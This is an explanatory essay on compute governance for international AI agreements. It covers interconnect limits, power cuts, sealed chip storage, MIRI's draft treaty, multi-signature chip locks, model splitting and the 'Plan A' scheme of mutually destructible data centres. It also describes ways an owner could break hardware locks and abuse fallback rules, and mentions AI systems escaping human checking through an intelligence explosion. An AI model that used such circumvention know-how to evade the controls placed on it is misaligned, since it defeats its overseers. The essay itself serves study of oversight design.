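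Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the prototype is far from something rivals could rely on. They call it "trivially spoofable" because the developer controls the machines that run the monitoring software. The monitor takes coarse measurements and doesn't cover every channel. The tests used four chips and small models, which poorly represent a production cluster, and left out the experiments that take up much of a real developer's computing time. They see the current version as a way to build confidence within one country, where an engineering team could install it in a couple of weeks. A separate 2026 prototype by Amodo applies the limit in dedicated network hardware, which should be harder to tamper with than software on the developer's own servers.

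The experiment also tested only one kind of training, a more basic problem that better hardware wouldn't fix. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful attempts. Most of the work is inference, which the model uses to make the attempts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their limits would prevent this kind of training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more pessimistic and predicts that limits on communication alone would hardly slow training. Its author would want at least one stricter check as well, such as proof that the declared inference accounts for more than 95% of a site's computing.

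This doubt seems well founded. The calculation for Llama describes the first and largest stage of training as it worked in 2024, and every limit derived from it weakens as developers shift computing to later stages. Interconnect limits are probably still worth having against a developer that wants to train a much larger model from scratch, but they are much less convincing against one that wants to improve a model it already has.

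### Cutting the power

Interconnect limits do almost nothing to prevent the misuse of a finished model, because they let inference run as usual. A model produces light traffic whether it is helping a hospital write letters or searching a power grid for weaknesses. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their method can't even tell which of two models is running.

Scher and Thiergart mention a version that would restrict inference. The Llama model, at its usual precision, doesn't fit in the memory of eight H100s, so a site whose chips were in groups of four, with only slow links between groups, would struggle to run a model of that size. But this would hinder legitimate uses of large models just as much, and smaller models would run as before.

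An agreement that aims to delay both training and inference has to stop the chips from running, and the quickest way is to disconnect the power. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do this in an emergency. Operators could cut power to a whole data centre, including its backup supply, or unplug only the AI servers. Cutting power to the whole site is easier to check from outside, through its power draw or possibly thermal imaging. It also shuts down any hospital records or banking systems in the building, so Scher and Thiergart want AI chips kept apart from other important computing. Checking that only the AI servers are unplugged requires cameras or inspectors inside, unless those servers account for a distinctive share of the site's power or cooling.

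Power readings are good at detecting large-scale use of a cluster but poor at detecting small-scale use. Restarting a whole cluster of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because the chips draw about 130 megawatts. Two servers with 16 chips in total draw about 21 kilowatts, which could go unnoticed in a large building's ordinary power consumption.

Cutting the power stops a cluster from running but leaves its chips and cables in place, so this measure probably adds little preparation time. Throwing a breaker takes minutes, and bringing a large cluster back into working order might take hours or days. An agreement could lengthen that by having inspectors remove the racks' power supplies or equipment that is slow to replace, such as transformers. This would be full separation, with the chips in one place and the equipment to power them in another.

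### Storing chips under seal

Sealed storage would move chips out of their servers and store them elsewhere, in containers that nobody can open without leaving a trace. It is the closest equivalent to putting warheads in a depot, and nobody seems to have worked it out in detail for AI. Scher and Thiergart come nearest, remarking in passing that an operator could prove its chips were idle by stacking them on a table instead of keeping them in server racks.

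Storage stops both training and inference, and it takes the longest to undo because the owner has to go through every step from transport to fault-finding. Any damage in handling adds to the delay. In the newest systems, the chips in a rack are so closely connected that the practical unit of storage might be a tray of several chips, or even the whole rack. Storing whole racks would leave their internal links in place, which would shorten the delay.

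The delay is also much longer for some uses than for others. Suppose that trucks can bring back 5,000 chips a day. A training run on 100,000 chips would need 20 days of deliveries. One copy of a large existing model needs about 16 chips, so it could start soon after the first truck arrives, and a thousand copies would need four days of deliveries. Most of the protection against someone running an existing model therefore comes from the seals and cameras, which would raise the alarm when somebody opened the first container.

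Some rules in MIRI's draft agreement would suit sealed storage, though the agreement doesn't require it. A party must give 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, an international technical body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the same body has certified their destruction. Without a rule like that, a party could write off chips as scrap but keep them.

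### Why MIRI would gather the chips together

The main physical measure in the draft agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would have each country move nearly all its AI chips into a limited number of declared data centres, which is close to the opposite of taking clusters apart. The move is meant to enforce limits on training set by a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be banned, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

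The rule applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task over any network. Countries would have 120 days to find all such clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites, and would then update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

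The limit of 16 is a compromise. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a set would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so an unmonitored owner could train a small model, but training a prohibited one would be impractical. A lower limit would be safer in theory, but Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than about 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

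Better algorithms would weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that pace, 16 chips could do what 144 can do now. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient, probably its most controversial provision, and lets the coalition lower the limit, perhaps to 8 chips.

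Scher and colleagues would gather the chips because they don't trust any way of monitoring them remotely. Given the weak security of current chips, the only other feasible option they see is destroying the existing stock. Barnett and colleagues likewise list using a small number of registered data centres as a way to simplify tracking and control. *Article VII* in the version of the draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about superintelligence, would keep inspectors on site continuously, with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

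The other purpose is to make the chips easier to disable if a party breaks the agreement and won't back down. The other parties can disable a few known sites much more easily than hundreds of scattered ones, and Scher and colleagues hope this prospect would deter cheating. The website version uses "destroy" where the 2025 paper uses "disable".

This is compatible with physical separation, which is useful when it divides parts that depend on each other, such as chips and their cables. Spreading working servers over many buildings does not divide such parts. Each server could still run a finished model, and inspectors would have far more places to visit. An agreement could sensibly keep all the chips in a few buildings and all the fast cables somewhere else.

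The draft, however, keeps clusters assembled. Gathering them shortens the time other countries need to notice a violation and respond, but it doesn't lengthen the time the violator needs to prepare. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a country with its chips intact might break out too quickly for anyone to stop it, but answer that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules should be enough. That answer depends heavily on governments acting within days, and cable removal or sealed storage would give them longer.

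Scher and colleagues designed the draft to prevent the training of dangerous models. They say that if such a model already exists, governments will also have to control inference, with more intrusive measures. The 16-chip limit would be little help in that case, since 16 H100s have enough memory to run a model with a trillion weights.

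## The case for sharing the keys

Unlike removing cables, a cryptographic lock could in principle restrict both training and inference, and the chips could stay in their racks and keep earning money. Under multi-signature control, the hardware acts on an instruction only if all the required parties have signed it. A hospital's chatbot could run all year on routine permissions, but a large new training run would need a rival government's signature.

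The other parties could easily give consent, but an owner without it would have to defeat the lock on thousands of chips before starting a large run. The other parties don't have to find the chips or reach the building, because permission expires wherever the chip is, even if it has been stolen or smuggled. Unlike a bandwidth cap, the lock doesn't depend on a difference in network traffic that better training methods might erase.

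### One request from start to finish

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The chip only has to store public keys, so an owner who takes it apart won't find a private key.

Suppose a company wants to use 10,000 chips for seven days to continue training a medical model, and the American and Chinese governments must both approve.

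1. The company describes the workload: the code, the starting weights, the number of chips, the amount of computation and the dates. It identifies the code and weights by fingerprints, which are short numbers computed from the files that change if the files change.
2. Each chip generates a random number, and the company attaches these numbers to the request.
3. Each government examines the request and, if it agrees, signs it with its private key.
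4. Each chip checks both signatures, looks for its own random number and compares the fingerprints with the files it has loaded.
5. If everything matches, the chip adds the approved amount of computation to an internal allowance. The allowance shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops when it reaches zero or the end date passes.

The random number prevents the company from using one permission twice. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses 128-bit numbers and calculates that after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10^25. In that design, the allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip has no permission left once a thief unplugs it.

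These steps combine features of several designs. The security circuits in *Embedded Off-Switches* count operations but can't identify their purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar licences as temporary passwords, each unlocking a set amount of computing that the owner can use for anything. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) adds the model's identity and a time window to the licence. Scher and Thiergart describe "workload approval", in which a verifier signs off each job, and estimate that it needs two to five years of development.

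Knowing what to sign is harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that a verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. The seven-day medical run might also be the fifth part of a prohibited run, with each part starting from the weights the last one produced, so the governments would have to add up all the computation used to produce each set of starting weights. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing anything else, might let a company answer such questions and keep its secrets, but they present this as a subject for research.

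The length of a licence determines how long chips can keep running after trust breaks down. If operating licences last 90 days, a government could collect a fresh one, leave the agreement the next day and complete nearly all of a 90-day training run without tampering with the lock. One-day licences would prevent this, but any break in communications could then quickly stop every chip. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests licences valid for several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. In *Resourced Authority*, chips check their licences locally, and inference must never depend on contacting the authority.

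### A key that three of five holders can use

If every keyholder had to sign, one lost key could stop every chip. A threshold scheme requires only some of the signatures, such as three of five. Each chip could store five public keys and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits one private key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it.

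A toy example shows how this works. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 13, so every result lies between 0 and 12. The secret is 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 2 and 1, and uses them to calculate 7 + 2x + 1x² for each holder:

| Holder (x) | 7 + 2x + x² | Share (remainder after division by 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 22 | 9 |
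| 4 | 31 | 5 |
| 5 | 42 | 3 |

Any three shares determine the curve, and the secret is the curve's value at x = 0. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the calculation reduces to:

3 × share 1 − 3 × share 2 + share 3 = 30 − 6 + 9 = 33, which leaves a remainder of 7.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 conspire without a third. They can get as far as 24 + share 3. Share 3 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 12, and each possibility gives a different secret, so all 13 secrets are still equally likely. More computing power wouldn't help them, because the two shares contain no information about the secret. A real key works the same way, with about 10^77 possibilities instead of 13.

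Any three of the five holders can sign, so it takes three refusals to block a request. A lost share has the same effect as a permanent refusal. After two losses, each remaining holder has a veto. After three, the key is gone and the chips that depend on it stop working permanently, unless somebody kept backups. The holders can prevent this by issuing a new set of shares while at least three survive. Collusion is harder to fix, because any three holders can conspire to approve whatever they like and the chip can't detect it.

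Rebuilding the key also puts it on one machine, where the operator could copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting each holder compute part of a signature from its own share. The parts combine into a valid signature without anyone holding the whole key. For the same reason, *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate. It also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if one is stolen.

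The mathematics doesn't settle who should hold the shares. Suppose the United States and China hold two each and a neutral body holds one. With a threshold of three, neither government can act alone, but the neutral body can side with either and decide any dispute. With a threshold of four, both governments must agree and the neutral body's share makes no difference. A government that wants a veto will insist on four, which gives its rival one too.

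### From a start switch to shared rules

Sastry and colleagues proposed a multiparty "start switch" in 2024. Modified chips would begin a large training run or inference job only after all the parties had signed it. Within one country, the signers might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They compared the switch to the coded locks on nuclear weapons, but called it speculative and possibly justified only in extreme scenarios. The switch could diffuse power by preventing one developer from imposing a dangerous model on everyone else, but it could also concentrate power, since each signer could block technology that the others want.

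*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, set out a more detailed design a year later. In this design, called FlexHEG, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can keep records, encrypt the data or block a job from running. The design would be public, so that any government could check it for backdoors.

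FlexHEG could enforce expiring operating licences, or require several states to approve each large training run. It could also put the rules themselves under joint control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, sign every change to the rules. The manufacturer would install the approvers' public keys during assembly. Each version of the rules would expire after a limited period, for example three months, and the device would then lock until its owner installed the next version.

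Without an expiry date, a state could put off installing a new restriction until its rivals had installed it, and then be the only one still able to break it. Agreeing on rules in advance also avoids much of the trouble with judging individual requests. The approvers might agree on a maximum amount of computation for any training run, and the guarantee processor would check each job against that limit without showing the approvers the code.

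Each government would still have to trust the device. *International Security Applications* suggests that if they can't agree on a single design, they could use two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that lock the device whenever their outputs differ. One bloc's enclosure could sit inside the other's. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

### Dual authorization inside a company

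*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more modest form of key sharing. SL5, short for Security Level 5, is meant to protect AI developers against the most capable state attackers. The preliminary draft, published in March 2026, calls for dual authorization, meaning that two people must approve a sensitive command before it takes effect, especially if the command involves a company's most sensitive models or the keys that protect them.

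For operations on the weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a custodian with the company's highest internal clearance. The company can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a key between them or by using software that waits for both approvals. The US government standard that the draft builds on suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals in an emergency.

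Dual authorization protects a company against a single bribed or careless employee. It doesn't restrain the company, because both approvers answer to the same management. Joint custody would require one approver to answer to somebody else.

Thiergart and colleagues also identify a weakness in any system of approvals. Current hardware can't prevent "composition attacks", in which someone combines several properly authorized operations to smuggle out data. The training run split into innocent-looking instalments poses the same problem.

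### Splitting the model

Joint custody can also apply to the model instead of the chip. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing a model's weights among several parties so that none of them could run it alone. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a cryptographic variant that splits each individual weight into shares. Computing on such shares is very slow, and Martic and colleagues ruled it out for training large models. *SpliTEE* (2026) still describes cryptographic methods of this kind as computationally demanding for inference.

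Scher and Thiergart adapt model splitting to international agreements under the name "bottlenecked, distributed inference". A model processes data through a series of layers. Most could run anywhere, even in secret data centres, but one essential layer would run only at a central site under international monitoring. Every request would have to pass through that site, which could count requests and refuse some. In a model with 100 equal layers, inspectors would have to monitor about 1% of the computing.

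Scher and Thiergart set several conditions for splitting a model between sites. The central site must protect its part of the model even from insiders working for the host country. Splitting is pointless if anyone else keeps a full copy of the weights. The central computation also has to be hard to reverse engineer or replace, for example by training a new layer to do the same job. Because the central site would mostly receive intermediate numbers, the other sites would also have to send it the text of every request and answer. It could then rerun a small fraction of requests in full to check that everything matched.

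Martic and colleagues tested how easily someone could replace a missing part of a model. They assumed that an attacker had the rest of the model and all the training data, and measured how much training it took to recover the original performance. The difficulty depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and location, and models trained by reinforcement learning were harder to restore. Withholding a larger part therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and a developer would have to test the layer it planned to withhold. The experiments predate today's large language models, so the results may not apply to them.

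Splitting a model would slow it down as well. Language models normally write one token at a time, and each token would have to pass through the central site before the next could begin. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a conversation can't exceed 20 tokens a second. Splitting would also add traffic. If the layer takes in 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, each token would require sending 32 kilobytes in each direction. A rack handling 6,000 tokens a second would need about 190 megabytes a second each way, nearly 2,000 times the proposed 100-kilobyte cap on its external links. The parties to an agreement would probably have to choose between split inference and a tight bandwidth cap for any given rack.

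### How an owner might break the lock

The owner of a locked chip can attack it in private for months. A brief change in voltage at the right moment can make a circuit skip a security check, and a focused beam of ions can rewire a circuit. To make such attacks harder, *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes putting 10,000 security circuits on each chip, which would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the nearby logic that the chip needs to work.

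That design is mainly meant to stop a secret, billion-dollar private project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Its author, James Petrie, considers it more ambitious to resist a state that openly attacks its own chips. Joint custody between rival governments would need to withstand such an attack.

FlexHEG relies more on its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish between two levels of protection. Verifying how someone has used a chip requires only that tampering leave visible evidence, while controlling future use requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker gets through. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for the lower level as the realistic standard, as in nuclear inspections. But evidence alone wouldn't stop a government that no longer cares about being caught. The other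 parties would be warned, but they would have only as long as the break-in took to respond before the government controlled the chips.

The history of secure hardware is a reason for concern. *Hardware-Level Governance* lists repeated breaches of SGX, a protected area inside Intel processors. A lock on AI chips would attract much richer attackers. If they found a way to break every lock cheaply, the whole stock of chips could become available for use at once.

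The number of chips an attacker needs also depends on what the attacker wants to do with them. *International Security Applications* notes that an attacker would have to compromise many devices to train a model in violation of the rules, but only a few to run or adjust one. Hardware locks, like cable removal, are therefore more convincing against a large training run than against a small group using a finished model.

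### Chips without the lock

Existing chips would remain outside the system for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. New chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old ones useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Old chips can run finished models for longer than that, so the parties to an agreement would have to store, guard, destroy or modify them.

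The fastest modification is a change to the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that some existing chips could support licences within a year. These chips would need to accept only authentic firmware, prevent a return to older versions and have secure memory. Petrie and Aarne point out that a voltage attack during start-up can defeat the authenticity check on chips that aren't protected against it. However, *Near-Term Enforcement* suggests that attackers might struggle to repeat physical attacks reliably on thousands of chips.

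Retrofitted hardware could do more. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that contains a guarantee processor. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG for existing chips in less than two years. But an owner could detach an added part more easily than a built-in one, so the retrofit would also need a secure enclosure.

### When one party refuses

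The main political objection to joint custody is that one party could halt everyone's computing. If every approver must sign each new version of the rules, one refusal eventually locks all the chips. *International Security Applications* describes a particularly bad case, in which a state secretly finds a way around the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign, shutting down its rivals' chips.

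The FlexHEG paper proposes fallback rules for this. The table shows what would happen if one of three approvers refused to sign a new version.

| When the current version expires | Effect of one refusal | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| All chips lock | Everyone stops | One approver demands concessions |
| Any one approver can extend the current rules | Current rules continue | An approver secretly extends old, looser rules for its own chips |
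| Any two approvers can extend the current rules | Current rules continue | Two approvers threaten a shutdown to pressure the third |
| Chips revert to a permanent baseline | Smaller or ordinary uses continue | One approver blocks frontier development indefinitely |

Several safeguards could limit secret extensions. Chips could report which version they are running and block a return to an earlier one. A state might still claim that some chips were lost in transit and run them on the old rules at a hidden site. Approvers could also keep their private keys in devices that number each signature, which would make it harder to approve two conflicting versions. The details of such a system remain a research question.

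The baseline addresses the veto most completely. *International Security Applications* compares it to a bill of rights, because no later rule could take away the uses it guarantees. For example, chips that serve customers might keep running while those used for research stopped. This would be technically very challenging in early versions of FlexHEG. Major states would also probably reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

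These fallbacks work well if the main danger is a new, more capable model, because when the approvers disagree, existing services continue and nobody gets permission to go further. They are less useful if the danger comes from an existing model, because any use the baseline protects from a veto is no longer under joint control. A baseline that keeps a hospital's chatbot running without a rival's consent may also allow someone to run the same kind of model for a cyberattack.

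### What exists so far

Some of the parts are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 contains keys fixed during manufacture, accepts only signed firmware and can prove its configuration to an outside party. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by licence. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could form the basis of a guarantee processor.

But current products fall well short of what rivals would need. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, depend on a separate processor in the server. They also say that commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks, which a chip's owner is best placed to attempt. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that full governance through the chip is not yet available for most hardware.

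*Hardware-Level Governance* found no prototype of multi-signature control for AI chips as of April 2026 and gave the idea its lowest feasibility rating, "speculative". Nobody has settled who would manage the keys, who could sign or what should happen when a signer doesn't respond. The survey rates embedded off-switches one step higher, as needing research and development. It cites an estimate that hardware to measure and limit a chip's computing would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

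Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because after 2030 developers may still be using the data centres now under construction. Even an 18-month programme that began today would miss the 2027 target.

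## The case for placing data centres within a rival's reach

A lock on a chip restrains its owner only until the owner breaks it. After that, if the chips are on the owner's soil, other governments can do little to stop the owner from using them without attacking the owner's territory. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, adds a second safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China would let their stocks of AI chips grow enormously, but each could switch off or destroy the other's new data centres.

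In the scenario, the two governments reach their deal in 2029, about a year before AI systems would have taken over AI research. That takeover could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems too fast for people to check the results. The deal bans this. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A the "least bad plan" it knows of. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

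### From tracing chips to exposing them

New chips would be easier to control than existing ones, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China. The two governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. Investigators would find most existing chips in data centres too large to hide, and would trace others through sales records. The AI Futures Project expects these two methods to account for nearly all existing chips.

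Owners would then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology needs another one to two years of work. 80,000 Hours puts the technology's cost at perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

Up to this point, Plan A resembles MIRI's draft agreement, but it would let companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training stronger models, up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. Companies would publish their training methods, and each government would regulate its own companies. In the mid-2030s, everyone would pause development at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

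Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique of the plan, describes a form of remote control in which American chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need them from the United States. These messages work like the expiring licences described earlier, so China could halt an American site by withholding them.

The last step is to choose where to put the data centres. In Forethought's account, the United States puts almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China puts its own in Canada. Mongolia borders China and Canada borders the United States, so each country's chips would be close to its rival's territory. 80,000 Hours names the same two countries but describes a looser arrangement that covers only data centres built after the deal and could use remote switches, foreign sites or both.

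Forethought says that under Plan A, countries would keep compute equal to their pre-deal levels in "cold storage", which mutual destruction wouldn't threaten. Plan A is therefore partly a physical separation scheme, since chips from before the deal would apparently stay out of the rival's reach while new ones ran where the rival could destroy them.

The foreign sites are meant to let a government destroy its rival's chips without bloodshed or starting a world war. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which covers a former US official's proposals for sabotage without any agreement, says that bombing sites inside China would effectively be a declaration of war. It also mentions that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and knocked out military systems, so there is little doubt that missiles can disable such buildings. A strike on an evacuated site in Mongolia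 would kill far fewer people than one on a site in Indiana. But Washington would still lose some of its most valuable property, and nobody knows whether it would accept that loss without retaliating against China itself.

### Why the authors want more compute

A simpler deal would freeze the number of chips, so there would be no new ones to destroy. The plan's supporters give several reasons for letting the number grow.

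One safety argument for making more chips is that companies could improve their systems by running larger models that write out their reasoning in readable words. If the number of chips were fixed, they would have to rely on better software, which might include models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can follow. Forethought, which is otherwise doubtful about increasing the stock of chips, accepts that this is a major advantage. More chips would also run more copies of the expert-level systems that are supposed to do the safety research.

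Growth also gives both governments a reason to stay in the deal. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and nations later agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. *Introducing Plan A* points out that arms-control agreements tend to break down, citing New START, the last US-Russian nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. A deal that delivered nothing for fifty years would probably collapse before the benefits arrived, so the plan is meant to deliver them within a decade or two.

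A larger declared stock also makes a covert one less important. If a government has hidden 100,000 H100s, that is 1% of a declared stock of 10 million but only 0.01% of a billion. Kokotajlo's group thinks a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

If the deal fails, both sides could resume the race with far more compute than they had when they stopped. Kokotajlo therefore wants the growth in compute to be reversible, with new data centres deliberately left vulnerable. If the deal breaks down, he wants them destroyed so that both countries return to roughly where they started.

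Forethought leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres, at least at first, and letting software improve slowly. Its main argument is that this approach is easier to reverse. If slow software progress proved unsafe, governments could build more data centres, but if mutual destruction proved unworkable after years of growth, they would have to persuade everyone to scrap an enormous investment. The drawback is that software leaks to covert projects much more easily than hardware does. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, a supporter of a similar variant guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

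Forethought's argument is a persuasive reason to start slowly. Governments could test remote switches and foreign sites on a small number of new chips before they let the stock grow a hundredfold. But the argument doesn't remove the problem Plan A addresses, because a government that wants larger, more readable models will eventually need more chips.

### What each side loses by defecting

According to Forethought, Plan A gives the United States 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20%. Their cold-storage shares are 80% and 8%, the same as their shares of compute before the deal. Suppose, for simplicity, that the world had 100 units of compute before the deal and has 10,000 when it collapses.

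| | Before the deal | When it collapses | After mutual destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 3,500 | 80 |
| China | 8 | 2,000 | 8 |
| US compute for each Chinese unit | 10 | 1.75 | 10 |

If the United States cheated and China responded by destroying American data centres, the United States would presumably destroy China's in return. The United States would then have about 2% of its compute left, and China would have 0.4% of its own. Both would lose almost everything they had built, which is the deterrent. But China's retaliation would also restore the United States' old lead, taking it from less than twice China's compute to ten times as much.

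The threat of a strike is therefore lopsided. If China cheats, an American strike would badly hurt the United States but at least improve its position relative to China. A Chinese strike in response to American cheating would worsen China's relative position, and the United States may already have copied its new model weights somewhere safe.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails, as Forethought explains. Under mutually assured destruction, fear of retaliation prevents the offence, which is a nuclear strike. Under Plan A, the offence is cheating and a strike is the punishment, so fear of retaliation protects the cheat by discouraging the punishment.

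A government would carry out the threat only if it thought the alternative was worse. Suppose China's leaders believe an AI catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as losing their data centres. Leaving aside who would win the race, a strike makes sense to them only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. If the strike also led them to lose as much again in other industries, it would have to lower the chance by more than 10 points.

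A defector with intact chip factories and billions of robots could quickly replace its data centres, so Plan A puts the factories and robots within the rival's reach too, in special economic zones. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would therefore mean destroying most of the physical economy, and doubts that leaders would do it. It notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which cost companies far less. A later president might also not share the fear of AI that led to the deal.

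Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also turn a false alarm into an economic disaster within minutes. The arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

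A defector could also secretly disable the remote switches in its chips, then quickly fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought would therefore bar the United States from having any military presence near its data centres or the country that houses them, and apply the same rule to other owners.

The arrangement also gets harder with more than two leading powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute without China's help, and China and Europe could break the deal together and the United States couldn't stop them.

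### Hosts with interests of their own

*Introducing Plan A* proposes offering other countries data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. These terms are generous, but a host country would also be agreeing to let one foreign power bomb another's property inside its borders.

Placing American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada shows the difficulty of choosing sites. Mongolia has no coast, and its only neighbours are China and Russia. Every American chip, engineer and spare part would have to cross the territory or airspace of one of them, so China could gradually cut off supplies to the American data centres without attacking them. Canada is a close military ally of the United States, so China would have to trust an American ally with most of its AI industry. Some imbalance of this kind is hard to avoid,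 because the rival must be able to reach the site quickly and the owner must not be able to defend it.

The host would also have to leave the site undefended. If Mongolia bought good air defences, even for ordinary reasons, it would weaken China's ability to destroy the American chips. Any agreement would therefore have to restrict the host's armed forces as well as those of the chips' owner, and a host that felt threatened might refuse.

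The host might also seize the chips, but it would gain little by acting alone. If Mongolia took over an American data centre, the chips would stop unless China kept sending "continue" messages. The main danger is that the host and the rival might act together. China could then control both the building and the messages, and would get a working data centre instead of a ruined one.

The United States could prevent this by requiring its own signature as well as China's, as in the multi-signature schemes described earlier. A government that seized the chips would then have to break the American lock before using them. The United States would also need to keep the model weights encrypted, or the seizure would give its rival a copy of the model to use elsewhere.

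### One cluster with two owners

Rival governments could also share a single cluster, much as European countries jointly run the CERN physics laboratory. The table compares Plan A with one plausible design, in which both governments must approve every project.

| | Plan A | Jointly owned cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | Each country or its companies | Both governments |
| Who holds the site? | A third country near the rival | A third country or one of the owners |
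| Who decides on its use? | The owner, within agreed limits | Both governments, project by project |
| What if the host seizes it? | The rival can stop or destroy the chips | Either owner can withhold its key |
| What if the agreement ends? | Each side can destroy the other's new chips | The owners divide, dismantle or abandon the cluster |

A joint cluster is much easier to watch because staff from both countries work in the same building and see the same jobs. Companies wouldn't need to publish their methods to the world, and neither government would have to threaten the other's economy to get this access. But the staff would also learn whatever the cluster discovered, and either government could quietly use those discoveries at home.

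Running a joint cluster would be harder than inspecting it. Under Plan A, an American company that kept to the rules could run a chatbot or test a drug without asking Beijing each time. The owners of a joint cluster would have to agree on what to run, in what order, and who gets the results. Giving routine work standing approval might let a disguised project through, but reviewing everything could create a very long queue.

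The choice of site matters even more than under Plan A, since all the shared chips are in one place. An owner that hosted the site would have the building, the power supply and one of the two keys. That would repeat the weakness of the Thor missiles in Britain, where the weapons and both keyholders were on the same base. A third country would be safer, but formal ownership gives little protection against a host that changes its mind. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment plant in France. After Iran's 1979 revolution the two governments fell out over the deal, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

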